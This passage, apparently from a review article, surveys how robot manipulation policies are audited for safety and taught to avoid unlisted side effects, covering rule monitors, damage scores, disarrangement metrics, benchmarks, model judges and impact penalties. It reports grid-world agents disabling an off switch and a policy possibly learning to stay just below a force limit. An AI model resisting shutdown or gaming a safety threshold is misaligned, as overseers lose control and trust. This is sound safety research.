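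The rules on contact probably explain part of the difference. A 300 N blow lasting a twentieth of a second breaks the force limit of Fan and colleagues, but Huang and colleagues ignore touches of up to one second. An arm that leans on a shelf with 50 N for two seconds passes under Fan and colleagues' rules and fails under Huang and colleagues'. The comparison is only rough, because the two teams made separate runs and may have used different versions of some policies. Still, a policy's safety score in these audits depends partly on which team's rules are applied.

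### Training and testing with the same monitor

Three of the teams also tried to make robots safer, and each measured the improvement with the rules it had used to produce it.

Peng and colleagues trained four policies on 8,000 demonstrations that a motion planner had generated and the monitor had filtered. Before training, the policies they could compare completed almost no tasks without a violation. Afterwards, the four policies completed tasks without a violation in 7.5–29.8% of runs. Training on the demonstrations therefore helped, but it is unclear how much the safety filter contributed, because they did not train a policy on unfiltered demonstrations. The planner already avoids collisions, so policies might have learned fairly careful movement even without the filter.

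More of the same data did not always help. Peng and colleagues increased the demonstrations per task from 8 to 40 on the cabinet tasks, where the robot puts an object in a drawer, but still almost no runs were both successful and free of violations.

Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 more directly, using 607 pairs of successful runs that started from the same state. In each pair, one run had a violation and the other did not, and they trained the policy to prefer the one without. The share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions, and success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. They tested on starting positions not used in training, so the policy had not memorised the scenes. But they used the same rules to label the training runs and score the tests, so the policy might have become gentler in general, or it might have learned to keep just below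 200 N.

Zhan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 feedback on its action sequences and let it revise them up to three times. The share of runs without a violation rose by 10.8 percentage points with feedback from their formal checker, and by 5.2 points with feedback from a second copy of Claude acting as a judge. The comparison favours the checker, because the checker's formulas also decided which runs were safe. Even so, the judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, either by calling them safe or by pointing to the wrong problem.

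Huang and colleagues avoided the issue by testing published policies instead of training their own. The developers of those policies had not used the rules, so the violation rates are the easiest of the four to interpret.

### Measuring the harm that a list misses

All these audits measure how far the task goal falls short of a longer list. None of them measures how far the longer list falls short of preventing harm. If A is the list, the missing quantity is

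P(harm | the run satisfies A)

and estimating it takes a judgement of harm that does not come from A.

The audit that comes closest to testing for unlisted side effects is Huang and colleagues' check of the monitor. People reviewed 100 of the monitor's verdicts, 81 that a rule had been violated and 19 that a rule had been satisfied, and confirmed them all. With only 19 "satisfied" verdicts reviewed, the error rate for that kind of verdict could still be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level. The reviewers also checked only whether the monitor had applied each rule correctly, not whether the robots had caused harm that no rule mentions, and the recordings showed people operating the robots by remote control.

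An easy first experiment would check the same runs against two lists of safety rules. The monitors of Huang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both work on recorded simulator states, and both teams have adapted them to LIBERO. Someone could record one set of runs in enough detail for both monitors and count how many satisfy both lists, violate both, violate only the first, or violate only the second. If 1,000 runs satisfied the first list and 120 of them violated the second, at least 12% of the "safe" runs would be unsafe by someone else's rules. The experiment would not detect harm that both lists omit, such as a burn. A damage score that covers every object, like the one Balaji and colleagues built, could replace the second list.

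Human reviewers could find harm that is on no list. They should watch only runs that passed, because the monitor has already caught the rest, and they should not see the rules beforehand, since a written list can make people overlook what it omits. They would need views of the whole scene and a list of everything that had moved or changed by the end. Language models could help sort the recordings, but they probably should not make the final decision, since the language-model judge missed 83% of unsafe runs.

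Two reviewers working separately can also estimate how much they both overlooked. Suppose they watch the same 300 passing runs. One finds harm in 20, the other in 18, and 15 runs are on both lists. The second reviewer found 15 of the first one's 20, or 75%. If 18 is therefore about 75% of the total, the total is

20 × 18 / 15 = 24

which is one more than the 23 different runs they found between them. The estimated rate of unlisted harm is 24/300, or 8%, and with 300 runs the true rate could plausibly lie between about 5% and 12%. Harm that is hard for anyone to see would make the estimate too low, because both reviewers would tend to miss the same runs. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harm, so they should describe each incident and rate how serious it is instead of just ticking a box.

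The experiment also needs either a simulator that models liquids and heat or a real robot with cheap laptops, because reviewers cannot see a spill that isn't simulated.

The same method could also test whether training a policy to avoid listed harms increases unlisted ones, which has not yet been tested. Fan and colleagues already have one version of π0.5 trained with their labels and one trained without them, and researchers could score both with Huang and colleagues' rules.

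## Detecting damage and disturbance without a rule for each hazard

Human reviewers can recognise a ruined passport without a rule about passports, but they are slow. Two kinds of automatic check are meant to detect the same sort of harm. One gives every object a health score that falls when something damages it. The other compares the scene before and after the run and reports what changed.

### A health score for every object

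OopsieVerse, the damage-tracking system by Balaji and colleagues, gives each object in the simulator a health of 100. At every time step, the software works out how much mechanical, thermal and fluid damage the object has just suffered and subtracts the sum:

h(t) = h(t−1) − (d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)

The three kinds of damage have similar formulas. Each ignores exposure up to a threshold and charges for the excess:

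- d_mech = Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)
- d_therm = Λ · (degrees above the hot limit or below the cold limit), and 0 in between
- d_fluid = Λ · max(c − C, 0)

In the fluid formula, c is the number of simulated liquid particles touching the object, and C is the threshold above which the object loses health. Λ sets how fast it loses health above that threshold, with a separate value for each object and kind of damage.

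For the mechanical formula, the software splits each contact force on an object into a part along the object's acceleration and a part at right angles to it. F∥ is the sum of the parts along the acceleration, and it is large when a blow sends a glass flying. F⊥ is the sum of the parts at right angles, and it is large when a gripper squeezes something that cannot move. The weights α and β set how sensitive an object is to each. A paper cup, for example, survives a fall better than a squeeze. E is the load the object can bear.

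Here are some of the published settings:

| Object | Load tolerated (N) | Health lost per newton above that | Temperature range (°C) | Liquid particles tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 80 | 100 | −20 to 50 | 20 |
| Wine glass | 15 | 100 | none | none listed |
| Vase | 30 | 10 | −40 to 60 | none listed |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 1 | none | none listed |
| Bag of flour | 150 | 100 | none | none listed |

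Now let the robot tip its mug so that 26 particles of coffee end up on the laptop. The laptop tolerates 20 and loses 5 points for each further particle:

d_fluid = 5 × (26 − 20) = 30, so h = 100 − 30 = 70

If the coffee stays where it is, the laptop's health falls to 40 at the next step, then to 10, then to 0. Twenty particles would do no damage, however long they stayed on the keyboard. The loss applies at each time step, so halving the step without adjusting Λ makes health fall twice as fast.

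No damage term can be negative, so an object's health score never recovers. Wiping the soaked laptop dry was enough to satisfy a rule about the state at the end of the run, but it does not restore the laptop's health score.

For fragile objects, the score is nearly pass-or-fail. The wine glass loses no points from a 15 N blow but all 100 from a 16 N blow. The coffee cup degrades more gradually, losing 50 points from a 200 N blow.

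### What the health score found

Balaji and colleagues ran GR00T on eight tasks without training it on them first. A run counted as safe only if it completed the task and nothing lost any health. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
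| Open a cabinet-style single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

The safety criterion is strict, because a single step slightly above one threshold makes a run unsafe. But an average health of 34 on the microwave door indicates damage well beyond scratches, at least as the formulas measure it. Much of it may have been to the robot, whose health also counts. The 4% is probably a single run, because all the published percentages are multiples of 4, which fits 25 runs per task better than the stated 30. In the last row, every successful run was safe but average health was only 29, so the damage happened in the failed runs, and a safety check on successful runs alone would have missed it.

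The same signal can help make robots safer. People steering the simulated robot to record demonstrations saw a health bar for each object, including those outside the camera's view, such as a wine bottle that had fallen behind the furniture. The researchers also recorded demonstrations without the bars, and they tried deleting every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95. Across five tasks, policies trained on the safer data completed far more runs without damage. A policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped the countertop in every run, but only 35% of those runs were safe.

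Subtracting damage from the reward also worked in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box and from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water past a laptop. In a task that involved putting down a plate, a robot trained on the task reward alone learned to drop the plate because that was the quickest way to get it to its goal. With the damage penalty, the robot put the plate down gently, and more than 80% of runs were safe.

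Like the audits that used one monitor for both training and scoring, these tests score a policy with the same formulas used to train it. The trials on a real arm are better evidence because people judged the outcomes by eye, since an object's health can't be read off real hardware. In the hardware trials described earlier, policies trained on demonstrations recorded without health bars behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, compared with 15% for policies trained on filtered demonstrations. The share of trials that were both successful and safe rose from 5% to 65%, while overall success barely changed (70% and 75%).

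With 20 trials on each side, a gap this wide would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The filter may explain only part of the gap, because the filtered set included demonstrations by people who had watched the health bars. The trials also covered only the kinds of harm the formulas had been built to measure, so it is unclear whether the safer policies would have avoided other kinds, such as damage to a passport.

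### Comparing the scene before and after

Comparing the scene before and after a run does not require knowing what causes damage. The comparison starts from the rule that nothing beyond the task may change, but measures how much changed instead of only recording a pass or fail.

*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, proposed two such measurements. Kinematic disarrangement is how far the robot has displaced things. Logical disarrangement is how many facts about the scene it has changed, with facts expressed as predicates such as "on top of", "soaked" and "cooked". Either can be the net change between the first and last states or the total of all changes along the way. If the robot slides the laptop 20 cm aside and then puts it back, the net displacement is zero and the total is 40 cm.

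Srivastava and colleagues introduced both as measures of efficiency, reasoning that a solution that disrupts the scene may be useless. To make activities comparable, they divide the robot's figure by a person's figure for the same activity, using 500 demonstrations they recorded in virtual reality. This helps account for changes that the task requires. For example, opening a drawer that holds ten pieces of cutlery moves each piece 30 cm, or 3 m in total, but the person also had to open the drawer, so the ratio is about 1.

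The ratio can still fail to distinguish a breakage from harmless movement. Suppose the robot opens the drawer but also knocks a glass off the counter, and the glass travels 90 cm. The total is then 3.9 m and the ratio is 1.3. A robot that harmlessly pulls the drawer out 9 cm further than the person did gets the same ratio.

Logical disarrangement can register a wet laptop if the simulator tracks wetness, as the one used for BEHAVIOR does. According to Stanford's *Extended States and Logic States*, part of the simulator's documentation, it stores objects' temperature, wetness and cleanliness as well as their positions. But a soaked laptop and a soaked dishcloth each count as one change.

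Neither measure seems to have caught on as a safety check. Stanford's *BEHAVIOR-100* page now lists the benchmark as deprecated and directs users to its successor, BEHAVIOR-1K. The successor's main scores depend only on whether the task's target objects end up in the right state, as Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*. A robot therefore loses no points for dropping the chopping board on the floor while slicing vegetables.

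They propose a corrected score. A goal no longer counts if the robot dropped a fragile object on the way or left a bottle tilted by more than 30 degrees. Each supporting object, such as the chopping board, earns a point unless it falls or moves more than 10 cm. This second correction rewards idleness. In the cabbage-cooking task, the figures imply four goals and five supporting objects, so a robot that never moved would score at least 5/9, or 0.56. The best policy they tested met none of the goals, disturbed some of the objects and scored 0.39. It is better to report credit for the task and credit for undisturbed objects separately.

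### One centimetre, six degrees, ten newtons

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) does report them separately. It is a benchmark of 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in simulated offices, studies and kitchens. Its software flags a run if any non-target object moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 N. Li and colleagues object to safety tests that count any touch as a collision, because such tests treat nudging a cup 2 mm the same as knocking it off the table.

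They tested three policies in scenes without extra objects and in scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles placed where the arm would normally pass.

| Policy | No clutter: success | No clutter: success without a flag | Clutter: success | Clutter: success without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| π0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| π0.5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

In clutter, 21% of π0.5's successes and about 30% of the other two policies' successes involved a flagged collision. Nearly all the increase came from loose objects. π0.5 disturbed a loose object in 3% of runs without clutter and 27% of runs with it, while its rate of pressing on furniture stayed at 8–9%. Six obstacles were enough to cause most of the deterioration. The researchers deliberately put the obstacles in the robot's way, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would hit things in an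 ordinary kitchen.

The most successful policy also had the fewest collisions in clutter, which is evidence against the RoboCasa audit's suggestion that more capable policies are less safe. Longer tasks again had more collisions. For π0.5, the share of runs that failed with a collision rose from 10% on short tasks to 23% on long ones, while the share that succeeded with a collision stayed at 9%.

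Li and colleagues set their limits empirically, and other teams have chosen very different ones. Fan and colleagues allow a bystander object to move 5 mm, Li and colleagues 1 cm, and Rasouli and colleagues 10 cm, even though the last two papers share several authors. No single distance can separate harmless movement from damage, because a vase that slides 5 cm across a table is unharmed but may fall and break if it slides that far at the edge of a shelf.

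### The two methods at the desk

Here is how the methods would judge six things that could happen during the mug delivery, assuming a simulator that models liquid:

| What happens | Harm | Health score | Logical disarrangement | RoboPRO's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee soaks the laptop | yes | laptop loses health | one change | no flag |
| Coffee soaks a passport | yes | no loss | one change | no flag |
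| The gripper cracks a wine glass without moving it | yes | glass loses health | no change | no flag |
| The mug ends up half over the edge | later | no loss | no change | no flag |
| A saucer slides 2 cm | no | no loss | no change | flag |
| The arm presses on the desk with 23 N for a second | no | no loss | no change | flag |

RoboPRO's limits miss all four harmful events and flag both harmless ones, partly because the desk example involves liquid, which the benchmark does not cover. If the robot had swept the passport onto the floor, the 1 cm limit would have flagged this even though nobody had thought about passports, and the health score would probably not have registered it.

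The health score misses the soaked passport because only the laptop, a camera and the robot have liquid settings in the published tables. Pouring water over the bag of flour would apparently not lower the score either. The "one change" in the disarrangement column also depends on an annotation, because BEHAVIOR's predicates apply only to suitable categories of object. If nobody has marked passports as soakable, soaking one would not count as a change.

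A comparison of first and last states also misses any event that leaves no trace in the properties it tracks. Fan and colleagues plot two successful but unsafe runs. In one, the contact force exceeds its limit and drops back within a single control step. In the other, the robot pushes a bystander object aside, and the object stays there until the end. Comparing the first and last states detects only the displaced object, whereas a health score, which takes in every step, could also detect the excessive force.

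No column records the mug half over the edge because it hasn't fallen yet, and RoboPRO exempts the mug anyway because moving it is the task. A general check on final states would help. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 97 risky manipulation tasks, keeps the simulation running for five seconds after the robot succeeds, with the robot held still. For placement tasks, it then checks whether the object is properly supported, how close it is to the edge, how far it leans and whether it is still moving. These checks aren't specific to mugs, so they could follow every placement a robot makes.

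Like the rule that nothing else may change, both methods can penalize the robot for what other people do. Srivastava and colleagues define disarrangement as change caused by the agent, but a difference between two states doesn't show who caused it. Neither method gives the robot credit for preventing harm. For example, if a robot catches a falling wine glass with a 16 N jolt, the formula counts the glass as destroyed.

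### What still has to be listed

Both methods still use lists. The health score uses a list of damage types and a table of settings for each object. The comparison uses a list of tracked properties, a few tolerances and, for each task, a list of the objects that may change.

These lists grow more slowly than a list of hazards. A household with 50 objects and ten sources of liquid, such as mugs and wet sponges, would need 500 rules to cover every pair. The health score needs 50 liquid thresholds, one for each object, and each threshold applies to all ten sources in every task. A new robot skill, such as watering plants, needs no new entries. Balaji and colleagues say their software can run on the 1,000 tasks of BEHAVIOR-1K and about 360 from RoboCasa once the objects have settings. RoboPRO's limits need no entries for individual objects.

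A short list ignores context. Twenty-six particles count as the same damage to the laptop whether they are iced water or sugary coffee, and whether they land on a closed lid or between the keys, unless someone has given the lid its own settings. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on limiting the harm when a robot breaks down, takes more of the context into account. It assigns a severity to each pairing of something in the home with the robot's body, the object it carries or that object's contents, so hot coffee near a person can count for more than iced water. For 50 objects, that makes 150 numbers, which is still manageable, but somebody has to choose them all.

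A missing entry in a table of settings is also easier to find than a missing entry in a list of hazards. A program can print every object in the scene that has no liquid threshold, and an engineer who sees "passport: none" will probably know what to do. But no program can print the kinds of damage that nobody has written a formula for, such as a magnet wiping a bank card, a scratch across a camera lens or bleach on a carpet.

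Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that people must enter the settings by hand and that the formulas only approximate real breaking and burning. They suggest that language models could supply many of the settings. Language models seem suited to this, since "does water damage a passport?" is a much easier question than "what could go wrong in this room?"

### Without a simulator

Both methods read the simulator's state. A real robot has only cameras, joint sensors and perhaps a force sensor in the wrist, so neither method transfers directly.

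Displacement is the easiest to measure, because the robot can photograph the desk before and after the task. But RoboPRO's limit is tight for a camera, because if each position estimate can be off by 5 mm, an object that never moved can appear to have moved 1 cm. The robot's arm may also hide part of the desk, and a stain may not show on black keys. Joint sensors can estimate how hard the arm pushes on a shelf, but they cannot measure the force between a toppled bottle and the glass it lands on.

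Some simple comparisons would still detect a lot of damage. The robot can weigh the mug with its wrist sensor when it picks the mug up and again just before letting go. If half of 300 ml of coffee is missing, the mug is about 150 g lighter, and the robot can report a spill without having seen one. The weight doesn't show where the coffee went, but the warning "something spilled, check the desk" would sometimes be enough to prevent damage to a laptop.

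### People and models as judges

A person or a program has to watch the video to check for anything that sensors cannot measure. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic checks with human review of 240 simulated runs. If the human verdicts are taken as correct, 95.81% of the violations that the software reported were real, and it found 98.77% of all violations. Those percentages fit 160 violations that both found, seven that only the software reported, two that only the people found, and 71 runs that both passed.

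The reviewers' judgments agree closely with the simulator state, but a real robot has no simulator state to check. Luo and colleagues warn that brief contacts and small changes are hard to see on video, so some of the seven supposed false alarms may be violations that the reviewers missed. The researchers also built one safety condition into each task. If the reviewers judged that same condition, as seems likely, their agreement is little evidence of how well people notice harm they were not told to expect.

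Rasouli and colleagues asked eight robotics experts to note what had gone wrong in each of 500 recordings of household tasks. The experts found that the robot often hit furniture, containers and other things it was not handling at the time. They split the recordings between them, so the study doesn't measure how often two experts would agree.

Vision-language models could process far more video than people can watch. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a model that predicts robot videos, used GPT-5 to judge whether robots had completed their tasks. To test this, the researchers gave it 32 still frames from each of 100 real recordings, half of which showed successes. Its judgments matched the human labels for 78 recordings, where guessing would average 50.

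That figure is for task success, which is usually visible in the last frame. Harm may be harder to detect, because 32 frames from a half-minute recording are about one per second, and a mug can tip and right itself between frames. The language-model judge in the earlier audit of AI2-THOR tasks also missed most unsafe runs. Models newer than GPT-5 would probably do better, but before relying on one, a team would need measurements showing that it agrees with people about harm in real-robot recordings. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on household videos that contain unsafe actions. It also proposes a monitor in which a small, fast model screens the video continuously and a large, slower one reasons about what is happening.

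Even a mediocre model judge could save reviewers time. Suppose 24 of 300 recordings contain harm and a model is right 78% of the time on harmful and harmless recordings alike. It flags about 19 of the harmful recordings and 61 of the others, so people watch 80 recordings instead of 300 and miss about five cases of harm. If they also watch a random sample of the 220 that the model passed, they can estimate how many harmful ones it is missing. They can similarly sample the runs in which no object lost health or moved more than a centimetre, to estimate how often those measurements miss harm such as a soaked passport.

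## Teaching robots to avoid side effects nobody specified

Training a robot on a damage score protects only against the kinds of damage its formulas measure. Other methods try to make a robot careful in general. They build on Amodei and colleagues' observation that leaving something out of an objective implies that it doesn't matter.

Amodei and colleagues also give two reasons to look for a general remedy. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. Side effects are also similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a robot that learns to avoid side effects in one job might be able to avoid them in another.

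### A penalty for changing things

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general penalty as a change to the robot's reward. At each step the robot receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from that baseline, and β sets how heavily to penalize the deviation. Unlike a hard rule, this permits a change when the task reward outweighs the penalty. A robot crossing a room should walk round a vase, because the detour takes little extra time, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs.

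The designer doesn't have to list harms but does have to chothe baseline, and the obvious choice fails. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the mug and loses 1 point at every step for each other object that differs from the baseline. The run lasts ten steps. At step 3, the person closes the laptop. The robot can leave it closed, or reopen it at step 4 and still deliver the mug in time.

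| Baseline | Robot leaves the laptop closed | Robot reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| What would have happened had the robot done nothing all along (inaction) | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| What would have happened had it skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction) | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The laptop was open at the start, so under the first baseline the robot loses a point at each of the eight remaining steps if the laptop is closed. The robot does best by reopening it. Under the other two baselines, the robot does best by leaving the laptop alone.

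Krakovna and colleagues produced the same behaviour in a grid world, a simulation in which a program moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the program moves to a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the dish. A score of 1 means the program left the sushi alone, and 0 means it took the sushi off the belt. With no penalty, the program scored 0.8. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties they tested lowered the score to 0, so penalties meant to prevent interference caused it.

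The inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would be if the program had done nothing, can lead the program to undo its own work. In one grid world, the program earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so the baseline treats an intact vase as a deviation for the rest of the run. Under several of the penalties tested, the program collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A household robot with this baseline might catch a rolling glass and then drop it to avoid the penalty.

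Stepwise inaction avoids this by penalizing each action only once. The robot loses a point for catching the glass and gains nothing by dropping it afterwards. But a comparison made right after an action misses delayed effects, such as a mug that rocks for three seconds before it topples. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both branches forward, with the robot idle in each, and compare the results. At the desk, this would detect the rocking mug's fall. It would detect a fall caused by the person nudging the mug only if the simulation also predicted the nudge.

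"Doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot in the middle of a task. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the penalty does not count coffee that the robot spills in the car. The desk robot has the same problem if its gripper opens when the power is off. Doing nothing would then drop the mug on the laptop, so the robot would not be penalized for spilling the coffee. A slow but safe way of doing the task could serve as the baseline instead, but someone has to supply it for each task.

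### How large is a change?

Counting changed objects gives a moved saucer the same penalty as a ruined laptop. Measures based on reachability depend instead on which states the robot can still reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the robot can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it cannot. The simplest measure is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), which is 1 when the robot cannot get from its current state s_t back to the baseline state s′_t. Breaking one vase already makes this penalty 1, so breaking a hundred does not increase it.

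Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over all possible states:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

With three vases, each intact or broken, there are eight states. If all three are intact, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of them, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking three gives 0.875. The measure grows with the damage, but not in proportion. With a hundred vases, breaking the first would still add 0.5 to d, and breaking the other ninety-nine would add less than 0.5 in total.

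The calculation also becomes unmanageable. A desk described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states and a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical beyond grid worlds and suggest using a set of representative states.

Attainable utility needs no such enumeration. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot some extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

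R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the robot could do on extra goal i after action a, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the extra goals are to wake the laptop, stack the coasters and bring the mug back, and that their values are 8, 6 and 4 if the robot does nothing. Tipping the mug over the keyboard changes the values to 0, 6 and 3, a total change of 9 out of 18. With λ = 0.67, the paper's default, the robot loses about 0.34 points. Carrying the mug level changes only the last value, from 4 to 3, and the robot loses about 0.04 points.

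In this example, the robot avoids the side effect mainly because of the laptop goal, and an engineer who thought of that goal could have written a rule instead. But Turner and colleagues drew their extra goals at random. They argue that damage makes many goals harder at once, including ones nobody wrote down, and in their tests as few as five extra goals were enough.

One proposed penalty counts a robot's gains in ability as well as its losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from disabling its off switch, because doing so lets it achieve more than it could if people switched it off. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that the robot also loses points for improvements, such as wiping up a puddle.

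### From small grids to a large one

Turner and colleagues compared versions of the penalty in five small grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. Runs lasted at most 20 steps. The table shows what each program did at the standard settings. The last three columns use attainable utility as the measure.

| Side effect | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
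| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | caused | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| Bumping into a person | caused | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| Disabling the off switch | caused | caused | avoided | avoided |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | avoided | avoided | caused | avoided |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | avoided | caused | avoided | avoided |

The program in the last column avoided all five, but it planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without such a model disabled the off switch. When the weight λ was above 1, the model-free program also never reached the goal, because the penalty for doing so exceeded the reward.

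*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moves to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid with billions of possible states. The program earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that don't affect its reward. The program used a single extra goal, which software derived from random exploration. The table compares this program with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

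| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove patterns in a still world | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A program penalized for differing from the starting state disturbed fewer green cells than one using attainable utility in two of the three still worlds, but it earned less reward. In the world where cells appear at random, it usually earned nothing. This fits the laptop example, since a starting-state penalty works only until something else changes the scene. Turner and colleagues tested the programs on the same levels they had used for training, so the table does not show how well the caution carries over to new levels. Raising the penalty far enough made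 the program stop moving.

These penalties do not need a formula, or even a predicate, for the harm. If the robot's state description includes liquid, the penalty can count a wet laptop as a lost ability even though no rule mentions it. But if the description is the same for wet and dry laptops, the penalty is the same too, just as two runs with the same labels get the same verdict. The robot also needs to predict the loss. Including wetness in the description helps little if nothing in training showed that wet laptops stop working.

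Krakovna has since doubted that any measure can be useful without some information about what people want. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, she mentioned a bucket of water, where judging the robot's effect depends on people's preferences about the bucket. The desk robot may close off just as many options by emptying a mug into the sink as into a plant pot. The remaining methods try to find out which changes matter to people.

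### Treating the reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the lava example, treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they tested:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward under w* | the robot follows w̃ in M̃])

Here w̃ is the set of weights in the written reward, w* is the true set, M̃ is the training setting, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If the training setting contained no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava fits the designer's choice exactly as well as one that gives it no weight. The software therefore treats both as possible and plans for the worse one.

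Suppose the engineers tested the desk robot only with empty mugs. The route over the keyboard earns 5 points and the detour earns 4, so a robot that maximizes its reward as written crosses the keyboard. The tests give no information about the value of carrying coffee over a keyboard, which could be −10, 0 or +10. In the worst case, the short route is worth 5 − 10 = −5 points, so the cautious planner takes the detour.

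The experiments used grid maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass for training, and maps with 5% lava for testing. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples each of dirt, grass and target squares. The method still steered the robot away from lava, because the numbers for lava were unfamiliar. It had more trouble when a classifier with no lava category first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.

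The method can avoid a harm that nobody has named, provided that the raw observations differ from those in training. If the camera cannot see into the mug, the robot has no reason to be cautious. The method also requires knowledge of the training setting and of the features on which the true reward depends, and it treats the written reward as reliable within that setting. If the engineers had trained with full mugs and forgotten to penalise spills, the method would treat the omission as evidence that spills are acceptable. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid beneficial surprises as well as dangerous ones.

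### Reading preferences from a room

A room that people have lived in contains evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an unbroken vase in the middle of a room where someone has been walking. The paper's software considers the pasts that could have led to the present scene and identifies which preferences make that scene likely.

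In a simplified version of the inference, suppose the owner has crossed the room five times and the vase is still intact. If an owner who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of all crossings, it would survive all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. An owner who cared would nearly always leave it standing. If both kinds of owner were equally likely at first, the intact vase raises the probability that this owner cares from 50% to about 97%.

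Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. One contained a toy train that would break if the robot stepped on it. A robot penalized for differences from the starting state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. With their method, the robot avoided both the train and a vase. In another world, the train was running and one of two batteries was missing, so the software inferred that the owner wanted the train to keep running. The robot fetched the second battery for the train, although its instructions mentioned only a door. The impact penalties they compared with their method counted using a battery as damage.

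The method failed when the vase stood far from anywhere the owner would have walked. The vase would have survived there whether or not the owner cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that it mattered, and the robot broke it. This failure depends on the software knowing where the owner started. If it allows for every starting place, some of the imagined routes do cross the vase. At the desk, a laptop that has stayed dry through months of coffee is good evidence that the owner wants it kept dry, but a passport just taken out of a drawer is not, because it has hardly been exposed to spills.

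Shah and colleagues gave the software hand-written features, such as the number of broken vases, and a correct model of how the world changes. They call these assumptions unrealistic. Without a feature for wetness, the software could not have learned anything about liquid from the dry laptop.

### Asking first and learning afterwards

A robot can also ask the user which side effects are acceptable. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the robot assume that no feature of the scene may change unless the user has said it may. The user grants these exceptions one at a time. Because questions bother the user, the robot picks the question that minimizes its worst-case regret.

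Suppose a delivery is worth 4 points if the robot moves nothing, 6 if it may move a coaster, and 10 if it may move the laptop. The robot can ask one question, and it should ask about the laptop. At worst, it learns that the laptop must stay when it could have moved the coaster, and it gets 4 points instead of 6. If it asked about the coaster, it might get 4 points when it could have had 10 by moving the laptop.

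Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where no safe plan exists without permission. The robot then asks as few questions as it can to find a safe plan or prove that there is none. The method requires a list of the features that might change and a model of how actions change them, so a robot with no feature for liquid will never ask whether it may spill some.

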